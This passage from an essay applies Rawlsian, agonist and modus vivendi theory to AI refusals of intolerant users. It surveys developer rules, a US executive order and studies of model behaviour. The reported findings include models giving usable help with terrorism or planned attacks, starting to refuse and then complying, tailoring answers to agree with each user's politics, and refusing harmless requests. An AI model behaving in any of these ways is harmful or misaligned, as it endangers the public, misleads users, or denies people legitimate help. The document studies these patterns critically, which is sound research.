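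A system can refuse to answer a question, avoid it by giving a related fact, or present all the reasonable viewpoints, an approach they call reasonable pluralism, after Rawls. If someone asks what share of the budget should go to schools, for example, a system avoiding the question might reply that schools serve children aged 5 to 18. They rate refusal as safe, clear and fair, but unhelpful and restrictive. They rate reasonable pluralism as helpful, fair and better at leaving users in control, but less safe and harder to follow. They also warn that refusal can stop members of a minority from learning their rights, and that a system which refuses only one side's questions is biased overall.

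Fisher and colleagues say that Rawls intentionally left "reasonable" vague. That is true of his account of reasonable doctrines, which he called deliberately loose, but he was much more precise about reasonable people. A system that sorts viewpoints without checking whether they treat others as equals uses the loose part of his theory without the precise part.

Fisher and colleagues show more clearly where they draw the line in the questions they wrote for testing models. They chose the kind of response they wanted for each group of questions, and describe these choices as subjective. They wanted refusals for 30 highly harmful questions, and either a range of views or an openly labelled bias for political opinions. But they saw no need to approximate neutrality for 48 statements drawn from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. A user who asks whether everyone has the right to take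 part in government should get a direct answer, without a summary of the case for excluding some people. Fisher and colleagues therefore treat basic rights as settled, much as Rawls did.

They also distinguished good-faith from bad-faith questions about 17 American conspiracy theories. They classed a request for the arguments for and against a theory as good faith, to be met with an open discussion. They classed "How much longer can they keep [conspiracy] a secret?" as bad faith, to be met with refusal. But a sincere believer would naturally ask the second question, because he takes the theory for granted, so a test meant to detect manipulation would penalise him for his belief.

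In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) tries to leave these judgements to the people who disagree. On a controversial question, his system would look for an answer that the same percentage of each side considers a fair representation of its view, with that percentage as high as possible. He calls this maximum equal approval. If 80% of one side but only 20% of the other approve of one draft, and 45% of each side approve of another, the system should choose the second.

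Stray relies on Mouffe's distinction between adversaries and enemies but applies it more generously than she does. He argues that excluding people with repugnant views from democratic processes risks a collapse into "brute power politics", and that an answer should respect people equally even when their opinions do not deserve equal respect. He would represent only significant positions, meaning those that many people hold or that have consequences for many people, and he expects to compare perhaps three to five groups at a time. A large intolerant movement would therefore have a place in the answer, while a very small minority might not. Once a system includes a minority position, however, he wants it to count equally.

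Stray's method may also reward a side for refusing to compromise. Suppose 60% of each side would honestly approve of a balanced draft. One side then organises its supporters, and its approval of that draft falls to 20%. Another draft gives that side's case more space, and 40% of each side approve of it. The method selects the second draft, so the organised side gains space by being harder to satisfy, just as A gained a larger share in the bargaining example by becoming more intolerant. He asks people whether an answer represents them fairly rather than whether they like it. This should reduce the problem if they answer honestly.

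### A floor that no community may lower

Kazeev and Phan (2026) think representing everyone's values is the wrong goal. In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, they call pluralistic alignment "dangerous if taken as the main directive". They cite estimates that about 30% of adults worldwide think a child needs physical punishment to be raised properly, and that 67 countries criminalise consensual same-sex acts. A system that follows local majorities must either accommodate such views or override them, and Kazeev and Phan see no neutral option.

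One proposal is a fixed floor of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Within those constraints, an AI system should solve the user's actual problem. It can adapt its language and manners to local custom, and its advice where values legitimately differ, for example between independence and duty to one's family. But it should not treat a view that falls below the floor, such as "bribery is fine here", as a legitimate basis for action. It should refuse only when no helpful answer satisfies the constraints.

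Kazeev and Phan answer the objection that this floor is Western by saying that each part has a benchmark independent of anyone's preferences. They check accuracy against facts, competence against results, honesty against a model's own internal probabilities, and lawfulness against the predictable application of rules. Leibo and colleagues would reject this reply because they think standards of evidence also vary between cultures. Kazeev and Phan have the better case about vaccines, since whether a vaccine protects a child does not depend on what her community accepts as proof.

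Kazeev and Phan have a weaker case about equality. They say their commitments keep an AI from endorsing caste segregation, but none of the four parts of the floor includes equal standing. An honest, accurate and competent assistant could help a legislator draft a bill that takes the vote away from a minority. The legislator would be using a lawful procedure, and officials could later apply the law predictably to every member of the minority. Kazeev and Phan say a value is a matter of legitimate disagreement if no external benchmark settles it and neither side violates the floor. By that test, the right to vote might be a matter of legitimate disagreement.

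They could reply that such laws make societies poorer or less stable, and that a competent assistant should take this into account, but a persecutor may accept those consequences. To exclude his bill reliably, they would have to add a commitment to equality, just as modus vivendi theorists have to add a moral minimum to protect group C.

### What developers' rules test

Developers publish two kinds of rules. Some, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, describe how a model should behave. Others, called usage policies, tell customers what they may do with the models. A refusal usually denies a user one answer, but a company that enforces its usage policy can close the user's account.

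The table covers the 2025 editions of the Model Spec, Anthropic's constitution, and four usage policies: OpenAI's (October 2025), Anthropic's (September 2025), Google's (December 2024) and Meta's for its Llama 4 models (2025).

| Subject | Rule | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Extremism | Model Spec: write no propaganda or recruitment material for violent extremists, but keep talking to curious or sympathetic users | The request |
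| Extremism | All four usage policies: do not use the model to promote or assist terrorism or similar violence | The request and its likely effect |
| Hateful content | Model Spec: produce no hateful content aimed at protected groups | The request |
| Hateful content | Anthropic's and Google's policies: do not use the model to promote hatred | The request |
| Hateful content | Meta's policy: do not harass groups or discriminate unlawfully in jobs, credit or housing | The likely effect |
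| Persuasion | Model Spec: write political arguments for a general audience, but not messages that manipulate particular people or groups | The request, especially its audience |
| Persuasion | OpenAI's policy: no political campaigning or lobbying | The intended use |
| Persuasion | Anthropic's policy: no deceptive election material or targeting of voters | The request and the intended use |
| Persuasion | Google's policy: no misleading claims about democratic processes that aim to deceive | The request and the user's intention |
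| Political balance | Model Spec: describe significant views fairly, but say plainly that violations of fundamental human rights are wrong | The subject of the request |
| Political balance | Constitution: stay even-handed where reasonable, informed people disagree, and state clear facts plainly | The subject of the request |
| Seizure of power | Constitution: never help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control, and weigh lesser cases by their process, accountability and openness | The likely effect and the means |
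| Seizure of power | Model Spec: no help with persecution or mass surveillance, and no erosion of participation in civic life | The likely effect |

None of these rules allows a model to refuse a request solely because of what the user believes. The clearest example is OpenAI's instruction that a model talking to someone attracted to a violent movement should encourage critical thinking and offer facts or alternatives to violence, rather than simply end the conversation. This is close to what Badano and Nuti ask of citizens who have unreasonable friends, although here a company is instructing a machine.

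A user's stated purpose can still change whether an AI should help. In its constitution, Anthropic contrasts a user who asks how to whittle a knife with one who asks the same thing so that he can kill his sister. Claude should refuse the second user because he has revealed his plan. The distinction is harder to apply to politics, where a single message may express both a belief ("I think heretics should have no rights") and an aim ("help me take away their rights").

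When the purpose of a request is unclear, Anthropic suggests imagining everyone who might send the same message and choosing the best policy for all of them. If a thousand people ask how extremist groups recruit, most are probably students, journalists, worried parents or moderators, and a few may be recruiters. A general explanation helps the majority and tells the recruiters little they don't already know, whereas a finished recruitment speech might help the recruiters a lot. Developers who reason this way judge likely effects across a whole population, as legislators do, so they don't need to decide whether a particular user is intolerant.

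The rules on extremism mostly concern violence, so they barely cover a party that wants to end a minority's rights by winning elections. If the party's campaigner asks for a leaflet that compares the minority to vermin, the rules on hateful content apply, and the rules on persuasion apply if he asks for messages tailored to the fears of elderly voters. A sober policy paper that proposes to end the minority's right to vote is a much less clear case, because it need not insult anyone. OpenAI's rule about participation in civic life may cover it. Under Anthropic's rule about power, winning a fair election would count in the party's favour, but taking away the minority's power to remove it later would count against it.

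OpenAI's Model Spec allows a model to write a political leaflet for a general audience, but OpenAI's usage policy bars a party from using the model for its campaign. The model can respond only to the text and whatever the user reveals, so a campaigner who does not mention his job may still get his leaflet.

Anthropic comes closest to Rawls's language when it says it wants Claude to act, where feasible, in ways that a very wide variety of people could reasonably accept. As in the technical papers, much depends on whose objections count as reasonable. OpenAI's exception for human rights is more definite, although governments and citizens still disagree about what those rights require.

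### Neutrality as a condition of federal purchases

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which directs US federal agencies to buy only large language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for such judgements or can readily find out about them.

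The order gives "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as its main example of an ideology that distorts AI. This illustrates Fisher and colleagues' point about neutrality. Someone has to decide which commitments count as ideology and which are neutral background, and a supporter of anti-discrimination policies would decide differently from the president. The order does not explain how a model should treat users who reject equal citizenship.

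In a December 2025 memorandum, the White House Office of Management and Budget told agencies to update their procurement procedures by March 2026 and to put the order's requirements into contracts for language models. A supplier that breaks the terms and does not correct the problem may lose the contract and have to pay for removing its system. The order covers federal purchases, not the versions companies sell to the public, although a company may prefer to train one model for both. It remains in force unless a president revokes it, Congress overrides it or a court blocks it.

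Suppliers can meet part of the requirement through disclosure, for example by publishing a model's specification or its standing instructions. Fisher and colleagues list such openness about bias as another approximation to neutrality. A company with a firm rule against helping people strip a minority of its rights might therefore be able to keep the rule and still sell to the government, if users can find out about it. An agency could still decide that the rule is ideological, and the supplier would then have to argue that equal citizenship is not a partisan position.

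## How AI models respond to extremist users

A developer may not know how reliably its model follows its published rules about extremist users. Researchers test this by posing as such users and recording whether the model helps, refuses or argues back.

### Requests for help with violence

In July 2026 the non-profit organisation Tech Against Terrorism released what it describes as the first benchmark, or standard set of test questions, for terrorist misuse of AI. It tested 27 models with requests that drew on real terrorist activity. According to its *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), the models fully refused 57% of the time. In another 15% of responses they began by refusing but then supplied the content. About a third of all responses gave a would-be attacker usable help that he could not easily find with a web search.

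The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* gave each request an openly harmful purpose, no purpose or a harmless one. Models complied with 17% of requests when the purpose was harmful and 42% when it was harmless, although the technical content was the same. The overall result is therefore an average of quite different situations. Models seldom help someone who says he wants to hurt people, although 17% is still alarming when the subject is terrorism. But a model can rarely check a stated purpose, and an answer meant for a student is just as useful to an attacker.

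The test was fairly small, with nearly 2,500 responses, or about 90 per model, all in English and covering 26 of roughly 150 kinds of misuse. Claude, Falcon3 and MiniMax did best, but 90 responses are too few to separate models with similar results. The sample also included two models with their safety training removed, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Excluding them would raise the full refusal rate only to about 61%, assuming every model received the same number of requests, so they do not explain the poor overall result.

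Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but about a third of those about some other weapons. The Combating Terrorism Center article suggests that developers built their safeguards around the questions they expected. It also treats its figures as a lower bound on the help a user could get, because the researchers sent one message per test and a real user can persist. That is probably true of a determined attacker, though a longer conversation also gives a model more evidence of what the user wants.

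The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten popular chatbots with CNN in November and December 2025. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings. The prompts included clues to the user's outlook, such as racist remarks or "incel" forum vocabulary. According to ASIS International, eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97% of the time. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more often than not, and Claude discouraged the user from violence in 76% of its responses.

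These results look much worse than those for the openly harmful requests in the terrorism benchmark. One possible reason is that the chatbots had to infer the user's aim from clues rather than being told it. The two groups also tested different products with different questions, and Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* described the second study as limited in scope and statistical rigour.

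The results for violent crime are more reassuring in a third test, *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which covered many kinds of harmful requests. Models declined 95% of requests about violent crimes but only 47% of requests for specialised advice. Overall, they complied with 21% of requests, ranging from 8% for the most cautious model to 38% for the least cautious. Refusal rates evidently depend heavily on which questions researchers choose.

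We can learn little from these figures about a party like Kach. A campaigner's request for a sober policy paper on taking away a minority's vote resembles ordinary political work far more than it does a request for a weapon.

### Known cases of misuse

Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 public cases in which someone used AI for practical help with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. The cases involve at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths. They show that attackers use chatbots, but not that the deaths depended on chatbots, since some attackers would have found the same information elsewhere.

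The count is also probably out of date. Arrests and prosecutions reflect what people did months or years earlier, and they exclude anyone who was never charged. The Combating Terrorism Center article largely accepts the sceptics' view that AI has so far made terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do. Its greater concern is isolated people who radicalise themselves, because a chatbot that takes such a person's plan seriously may encourage him even if it gives him no technical help.

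Recognising a dangerous user does not always prevent an attack. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that a shooting at a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, killed eight people in February 2026. Months earlier, according to beSpacific's *Killer Apps*, OpenAI staff had flagged the suspect's use of ChatGPT for possible links to violence. The company closed the account but did not alert the police. Whatever the attacker's motives, the case shows that closing an account may do little to stop someone who has already decided to use violence. A company that reports users to the police more readily will catch some dangerous people, but it will also report many who were only writing fiction or venting anger.

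### Hateful ideas and the wording of refusals

Most people who ask about an extremist idea do not plan to act on it. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested how six models respond to ordinary users who raise antisemitic or extremist claims. Its report, *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026), covers more than 25,000 chats from August to October 2025. The ADL gave models credit for recognising and rebutting harmful claims. Claude scored 80 out of 100. Grok scored 21, according to *Elon Musk's Grok just ranked worst among AI chatbots* (Tom's Guide).

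Models dealt best with old, familiar claims, such as Holocaust denial, and worst with extremist material. They also did better at answering survey questions than at summarising documents. Some summaries repeated, without warning or rebuttal, arguments that Jews control the financial system. The ADL counts this as a failure, and it is one if the user is a teenager who found the document online. But a historian who asks for a summary of a propaganda pamphlet may want only the summary, without a rebuttal after each paragraph.

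The ADL also had to decide which criticism of Zionism counts as antisemitic. People with no sympathy for extremism dispute where that line falls, so a model could lose marks for drawing it differently from the ADL as well as for failing to notice hatred.

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* found that 70% of models' refusals gave an ethical reason and 23% gave no reason. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals, while the older GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. Refusals often judged the request negatively. Mouffe would expect some users to feel that the model regarded them as bad people, though the finding describes only what models write, not how users react. A refusal without a reason avoids moralising, but it leaves users to guess whether they broke a rule, used a sensitive word or encountered a software fault.

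### Whether the user's identity matters

A model may respond to what it infers about a person as well as to the request. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) found that changing a model's internal estimate of the user's intentions changed how often it refused the same harmful request. Considering intentions may be sensible, as in Anthropic's example of the man who wants a knife to kill his sister, but refusing people because of their politics or ethnic group is much harder to defend.

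*ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) gave GPT-3.5 requests from imaginary users and found that refusals varied with the user's stated age, gender, ethnicity and favourite American football team. The model seemed to infer fans' politics from their team. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with survey questions on ten disputed subjects, including abortion, immigration and the war in Gaza. Before each question came a short biography of the user. The biographies combined different political views, races, genders, ages and levels of education to create 2,700 imaginary users. The questions were the same for every user. The table gives first-attempt refusal rates for the three models where political ideology made a clear difference.

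| Model | Conservative user | Politically neutral user | Liberal user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.6% | 33.3% | 21.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 13.5% | 7.0% | 3.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.5% | 11.9% | 16.2% |

All three refused conservatives more often than liberals, but they differed in how they treated neutral users. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused neutral users least, which suggests that mentioning any political identity made it more cautious. GPT-6 Luna refused 2.4% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 5.4%, and neither model's refusal rate varied by as much as five percentage points across any characteristic. Telling a model about its user therefore does not inevitably lead to unequal treatment.

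Refusal rates also varied by race, but not in a consistent direction. Llama 3.1 8B refused Indigenous users 43% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% for every other group. Llama 4 Scout and Claude Haiku 5.5 refused white users most often. A single political bias among developers would not easily explain these patterns.

The imaginary users were ordinary conservatives and liberals, not extremists, and they asked the model to rate a statement on a five-point scale. A refusal therefore withheld only an opinion, which is a much smaller loss than being denied practical help. Refusals also depended heavily on the subject, and Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 72% of the questions about abortion. Even so, the results should worry a developer who says that its model judges requests rather than beliefs, because only the user's biography changed between otherwise identical requests.

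The models that did answer shifted towards the user's stated politics. On the five-point scale, GPT-6 Luna's answers to liberals and conservatives differed by about 0.7 points, and Llama 4 Scout's by 1.1. GPT-6 Luna showed this gap even though it refused the two groups almost equally, which supports the complaint by Vishwarupe and colleagues that a model can look balanced overall while agreeing with each user in turn. The study did not test intolerant users, but if the tendency extends to them, it would make a model less likely to challenge the people who most need to hear counterarguments.

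A model's response may depend on whom a request targets as well as who makes it. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compared how three models handled requests to demean people of different genders, religions, sexual orientations and nationalities. In one example, a model wrote an essay against giving Canadians significant roles in technology firms and added a disclaimer. In another, a model refused to write that Pakistanis are unworthy of education and health care. The second request is also nastier, so the examples do not prove that nationality made the difference. A developer could test this by changing only the group named in a request.

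### Harmless requests that models refuse

A model can easily look safe by refusing more requests, but it then also turns away people who meant no harm. Researchers often measure this problem with XSTest, a set of harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" a computer process. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), eight recent models fully refused between 1% and 11% of these questions. Three of them, two Claude models and GPT-5.6 Sol, also responded safely to nearly all the harmful requests, so a model can be very cautious about real dangers while refusing no more than about one in nine of these harmless questions.

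Other models strike a worse balance. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested models on ToxiGen, a collection of hateful and harmless statements about minority groups, and found that models from the same family tend to behave alike across versions and sizes. The Falcon and Jais families intervened often, while Qwen models seldom refused harmless material. Falcon3 was among the safest models in the terrorism benchmark, but given this result, it may have done well partly because it refuses a lot in general.

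Needless refusals can also hinder people whose work involves dealing with hatred. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked 16 openly available models to do three harmless tasks while taking on one of 15 identities, such as that of a Muslim or a person with a disability. Models with an assigned identity refused to rate how offensive a text was 14.7% of the time on average, compared with 1.4% for a simple logic exercise. They refused much less often without an assigned identity, so a moderator who only wants help sorting abusive messages should encounter fewer refusals.

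Refusal rates also varied by group when models were given an identity themselves, rather than told about the user's. Across the two sensitive tasks, models refused 14.7% of the time when told to respond as a Black person, 12.3% as a white person and 5.6% as a Christian. The high rate for white people suggests that some models react to any mention of race.

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier research overestimated the effect of identity. The choice of model and task mattered more, and several newer models hardly refused anything. In the offensiveness task, the refusal rate fell from 87.4% for Llama 2 13B to 0.1% for Llama 3.2 3B. The decline was uneven, and one of Google's Gemma 2 models refused 13.2% of the time although its predecessors had almost never refused. These were small and medium-sized models, so the figures may not describe the largest commercial ones.

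### Whether people agree on what crosses the line

Developers can train a model to recognise hatred only if someone first labels examples of it. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to label AI responses to questions about gender. Each person rated five responses for toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities, which produced 27,375 ratings.

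Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. Political views and ethnicity had no statistically significant effect on toxicity ratings, although conservatives found the responses more emotionally aware than liberals did. The lack of a significant political effect on toxicity ratings is a little surprising, since all the material concerned gender, and many people would expect liberals and conservatives to disagree about what is toxic there. The result might be different for immigration or religion.

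Most of the disagreement was within groups. Ali and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if raters agree perfectly and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. For toxicity, it was between 0.33 and 0.44 in each group they examined. Two liberal women could easily disagree about the same response, so a developer would not get a clear boundary by asking what women or liberals think.

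Raters differed on a given quality for about 85% of the responses, though that figure includes differences as small as "agree" versus "strongly agree". Some differences matter more, and the usual way of settling them, a majority vote, can hide a serious objection. If two raters find a joke acceptable and a third, who belongs to the group it mocks, finds it extremely toxic, a majority vote labels the joke acceptable. The third rating then has no effect on a model trained on that label.

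Ali and colleagues found that training models on all the ratings reduced toxicity by about 53% more than training them on majority votes. This is a good practical reason to keep the minority's judgements, though it doesn't show that the minority is right in each case. The comparison also depends on scores from another AI system. Ali and colleagues report that this system agreed with human experts 85% of the time.

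In *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X*, Pournaki and Olbrich (2026) tried to draw a distinction closer to the one between adversaries and enemies. They separated antagonising rhetoric from criticism in more than 17 million German tweets from 2021 to 2023. A tweet antagonises someone if it presents them as an enemy or threat, or attacks them with contempt. It criticises them if it objects to their actions or ideas but treats them as a legitimate participant in politics. By this measure, about a third of the tweets were antagonising, and right-leaning users antagonised others more than left-leaning users did.

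To create a standard for the computer to copy, the two researchers separately labelled 1,000 tweets as antagonising, critical or neither. They disagreed about 256. Their score on Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.57. We can work backwards from that score to see what it means:

1. They agreed about 744 tweets.
2. Given how often each of them used each label, chance alone would have produced agreement on about 405.
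3. They therefore agreed on 339 more than chance, out of a possible 595.
4. Dividing 339 by 595 gives 0.57.

This is moderate agreement between two native speakers who know German politics well and had written the definitions themselves. They settled their disagreements by discussion, then tested an AI model against the agreed labels. The model scored 0.7 on a scale where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms.

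These errors are tolerable when estimating how much antagonising rhetoric there is on a platform, because Pournaki and Olbrich could correct for them statistically. But that correction applies only to the overall estimate, so it doesn't help a user when a system wrongly classes his message as antagonising and refuses to answer.

Pournaki and Olbrich refer to Mouffe but say they do not claim to measure her categories. Mouffe sees antagonism as a permanent possibility in politics that may exist even where nobody expresses it. Pournaki and Olbrich also acknowledge that agonistic debate can be passionate and heated, so their category of criticism covers only part of it. Under their categories, a socialist who calls a banker a greedy idiot would count as antagonising him, even if she accepts his right to vote and stand for office.

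Missing a polite extremist would be the more dangerous mistake. A politician may courteously propose that members of one religion should lose the vote. Mouffe would count him as an enemy, but a system trained to detect threats and contempt could easily miss him.

### Whether talking changes minds

A model can argue with intolerant users instead of helping them or refusing to talk to them. The best evidence that this might work comes from research on conspiracy theories, many of which extremist movements use to recruit people. In two experiments published in 2024, Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and then discussed it with an AI system that tried to change their minds. Their belief fell by 0.79 standard deviations in one experiment and 1.15 in the other, unusually large effects for a short conversation.

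In those experiments, participants believed they were talking to a neutral AI system, so they might have trusted it because it seemed impartial. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested this and other explanations in two further experiments with 2,193 people. They told some participants in advance that the AI would try to persuade them and presented the exchange to others as a debate. Some received shorter replies, and some received a single message with no conversation. The AI still weakened participants' beliefs in every case. The effect became much smaller only when they instructed the AI to persuade without facts or reasoned argument.

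The result suggests that people who believe conspiracy theories can respond to evidence. Costello and colleagues suggest that humans could do as well as the AI if they had the same evidence to hand, a more hopeful view of argument than Mouffe's. But participants had volunteered for paid surveys, and the experiments included anyone who rated their belief in a theory at least 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 meant "uncertain". A committed member of an extremist group may refuse the conversation or leave after the first message.

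Correcting false beliefs also addresses only part of what makes a person intolerant. Evidence can disprove a man's claim that a minority secretly controls the banks, but he may accept this and still think its members should lose the vote. Francesca faced the same difficulty with Marco, which is why Badano and Nuti wanted her to appeal to his family history and his Catholicism as well as to evidence.

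*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested the method when few facts were available. It reports one experiment with 472 people after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and another with 1,042 people after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All the participants held conspiratorial views about the event. In both experiments, discussing the conspiracy theory with the AI lowered belief by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with discussing an unrelated subject with it. The AI also lowered belief more than a list of known facts did. After the attempt on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the AI relied more on urging caution and asking questions.

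The follow-ups gave mixed results. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police found another gunman on his property. Participants who had debated the earlier conspiracy theory were less likely to think the truth about this incident would stay hidden. After the Kirk experiment, 872 people returned to answer questions about a later attack on a church in Michigan. The conversation had no significant effect on their belief in conspiracy theories about that attack, but it slightly reduced their belief in such theories in general.

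In the Kirk experiment, the conversations did not change support for political violence. Support was already very low in every group, so it had little room to fall. We still don't know whether a model can talk someone out of supporting violence, and an experiment with ordinary survey participants is unlikely to settle it. Researchers would need to recruit people who do support violence, which is difficult, and risky if the conversation makes them angrier.

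A model that can argue people out of a conspiracy theory might also help an intolerant user reconsider his views, but an extremist group could try to use the same ability to recruit him. The experiments on conspiracy theories tested neither use.

Giving the task to a well-meaning company is also dangerous. Badano and Nuti's duty of pressure falls on many citizens, who disagree with one another and have to listen as well as argue. A developer that told its model to press users about their politics could give millions of people the same opponent, which would be following instructions, wouldn't know their lives as a friend does, and would have no grievances of its own to share. If the developer had misjudged who was unreasonable, the model would repeat the mistake in every conversation.

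Telling users that the model aims to change their beliefs would be more honest. *Just the Facts* suggests that a developer would lose little by this, since the AI reduced conspiracy beliefs even when people knew it was trying to. For the same reason, a warning may do little to protect someone from a model that argues for a false or hateful view. Costello and colleagues found that persuasion depended on evidence, but users who cannot check a model's evidence may find invented facts just as convincing.

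## What each theory implies for AI refusals

Modus vivendi, political liberalism and agonism are theories about states, parties and citizens, so we have to infer what they imply for chatbots. The inferences depend on how closely a chatbot's refusal resembles exclusion by a state.

### How a refusal differs from exclusion by a state

Police can enforce a court's ban on a party, but a user can still write a leaflet that a model refuses to write. In *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, Brown (2026) points out that limits on a chatbot's answers do not stop its users from speaking or make it harder for them to reach an audience.

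This difference matters most for political liberalism. *Artificial Persons*, a 2026 paper on whether AI systems could count as persons in John Rawls's theory, quotes his view that public reason is for citizens who, as a collective body, "exercise final political and coercive power over one another". A company that declines to draft a leaflet has no such power over the user, so it does not owe him the kind of justification that Rawls demanded of lawmakers. The refusal is more like leaving him out of a bargain, because the company sets its terms without regard to what he would accept.

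People can still lose something important when an AI refuses to answer. Brown discusses the idea that freedom of expression includes a right to receive information, since citizens need to be well informed and need their fellow voters to be too. In 1972 the US Supreme Court acknowledged that the government had limited the rights of Americans who wanted to hear the Belgian Marxist Ernest Mandel by denying him a visa. Brown considers this right mainly as an objection to laws that restrict chatbots, and applying it to a company's own refusals requires a further argument. That argument is stronger for a user who needs to know how to register to vote than for one who wants help writing campaign material.

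*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) defines censorship as explicit refusals that result from the political sensitivity of a request. By this definition, a model may be censoring a user both when it refuses to criticise a king and when it refuses to help remove the king's critics from the electoral roll. The definition is useful for counting refusals, but it does not account for what the user wants to do to other people.

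A private provider also has more freedom than a state to choose whom it serves and how. Leibo and colleagues mention a religious baker who might refuse to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. Even if the baker is wrong to refuse, the couple can usually buy a cake elsewhere. AI companies may even have a right to refuse. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated social media companies' moderation decisions as expression. Brown thinks the same reasoning arguably covers a developer's decision to keep its chatbot from producing certain kinds of speech. He adds that this is a very American way of thinking, and that users may not see a safeguard as expressing any message.

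Fisher and colleagues list variety among AI systems as one way to approximate political neutrality. A user who dislikes one model's biases can switch to a model with different ones, but switching does not help if every model refuses the same things. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) describes a job applicant who learned that every firm he had applied to used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down for a mental health condition. According to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that such systemic exclusion is unfair even if the algorithm is accurate overall.

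Creel has also argued that people shut out in this way could reasonably reject the whole system if a feasible and cheap alternative would reduce the exclusion without shifting it to others. This test works well for refusals. A man could reasonably reject the arrangement if every developer used the same faulty filter and no model would help him with his taxes. But if every model refused to help him threaten an official, he would have no reasonable complaint, because any alternative would put the official in more danger.

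Refusals are more like state action because a single rule reaches so many people. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that people can find and count the posts a platform deletes, whereas only the user sees a refusal. Refusals also affect tasks that social media moderation never did, such as drafting a letter or organising a meeting. A court that bans a party publishes its reasons, and the party's voters know what they have lost, but a model may refuse the same request from a million people without any of them learning about the others. A refusal is much milder than a ban, but harder to challenge because it is less visible.

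Courts also know whom they are judging, whereas a model may have to guess a user's beliefs from a few lines of text and will sometimes be wrong. People would rightly be outraged if a state disqualified election candidates on such evidence. A refusal is milder than disqualification, which makes these errors easier to excuse when a user loses a piece of propaganda, but not when he loses help with everyday tasks.

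### Five requests

Suppose a user writes that only members of his faith should vote. He then asks a model for:

1. help with a tax form
2. the best case for his view, with replies
3. a leaflet to win voters over to it
4. a lawful procedure for striking his opponents from the electoral roll
5. a threat to send to an election official

A second user, who hasn't mentioned a creed, also asks for a lawful way to remove his opponents from the roll. Every verdict in the table is an inference from a theory developed for other purposes.

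| Request | Modus vivendi | Political liberalism | Agonism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax form | Help | Help | Help |
| Case for his view, with replies | Help, unless the settlement forbids such advocacy | Help | Help, with forceful replies |
| Leaflet | Help, if the settlement allows peaceful campaigning | Refuse, but leave him free to campaign | Refuse, but offer a leaflet that leaves everyone's vote alone |
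| Striking opponents from the roll (first user) | Refuse if the opponents could disturb the peace | Refuse | Refuse |
| Striking opponents from the roll (second user) | Refuse if the opponents could disturb the peace | Refuse | Refuse |
| Threat | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The theories agree that an AI should help the user with his tax form, because the form doesn't affect anyone else's vote and refusing would only punish him for a belief. For John Horton, paying taxes is evidence that the user accepts the political order. Rawls would let him keep the benefits of citizenship. Chantal Mouffe would count him as an enemy because he denies other people's right to take part, but filling in a tax form is not part of the political struggle.

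The AI also has good reason to explain his view and the replies to it, because a student, a priest or one of the people he wants to disenfranchise might ask for the same explanation. Rawls's duty of civility does not apply to private discussion, and Mouffe wants political conflict in the open. However, a modus vivendi might forbid advocating his view, much as the Greek constitution forbids proselytism.

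The theories treat the leaflet differently. Under a modus vivendi that permits peaceful campaigning, the user is keeping to the terms. Rawls would also let him campaign, but that right does not oblige anyone to help him, so a Rawlsian can tolerate the leaflet and still refuse to write it. Mouffe would object that the campaign aims to remove his opponents from politics. That objection would not apply to a leaflet asking people to vote for his faith's views on gambling or divorce, and a model could offer to write that instead.

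The refusal tilts the election only against a campaign whose success would stop other people from voting, because rival campaigns can still get help.

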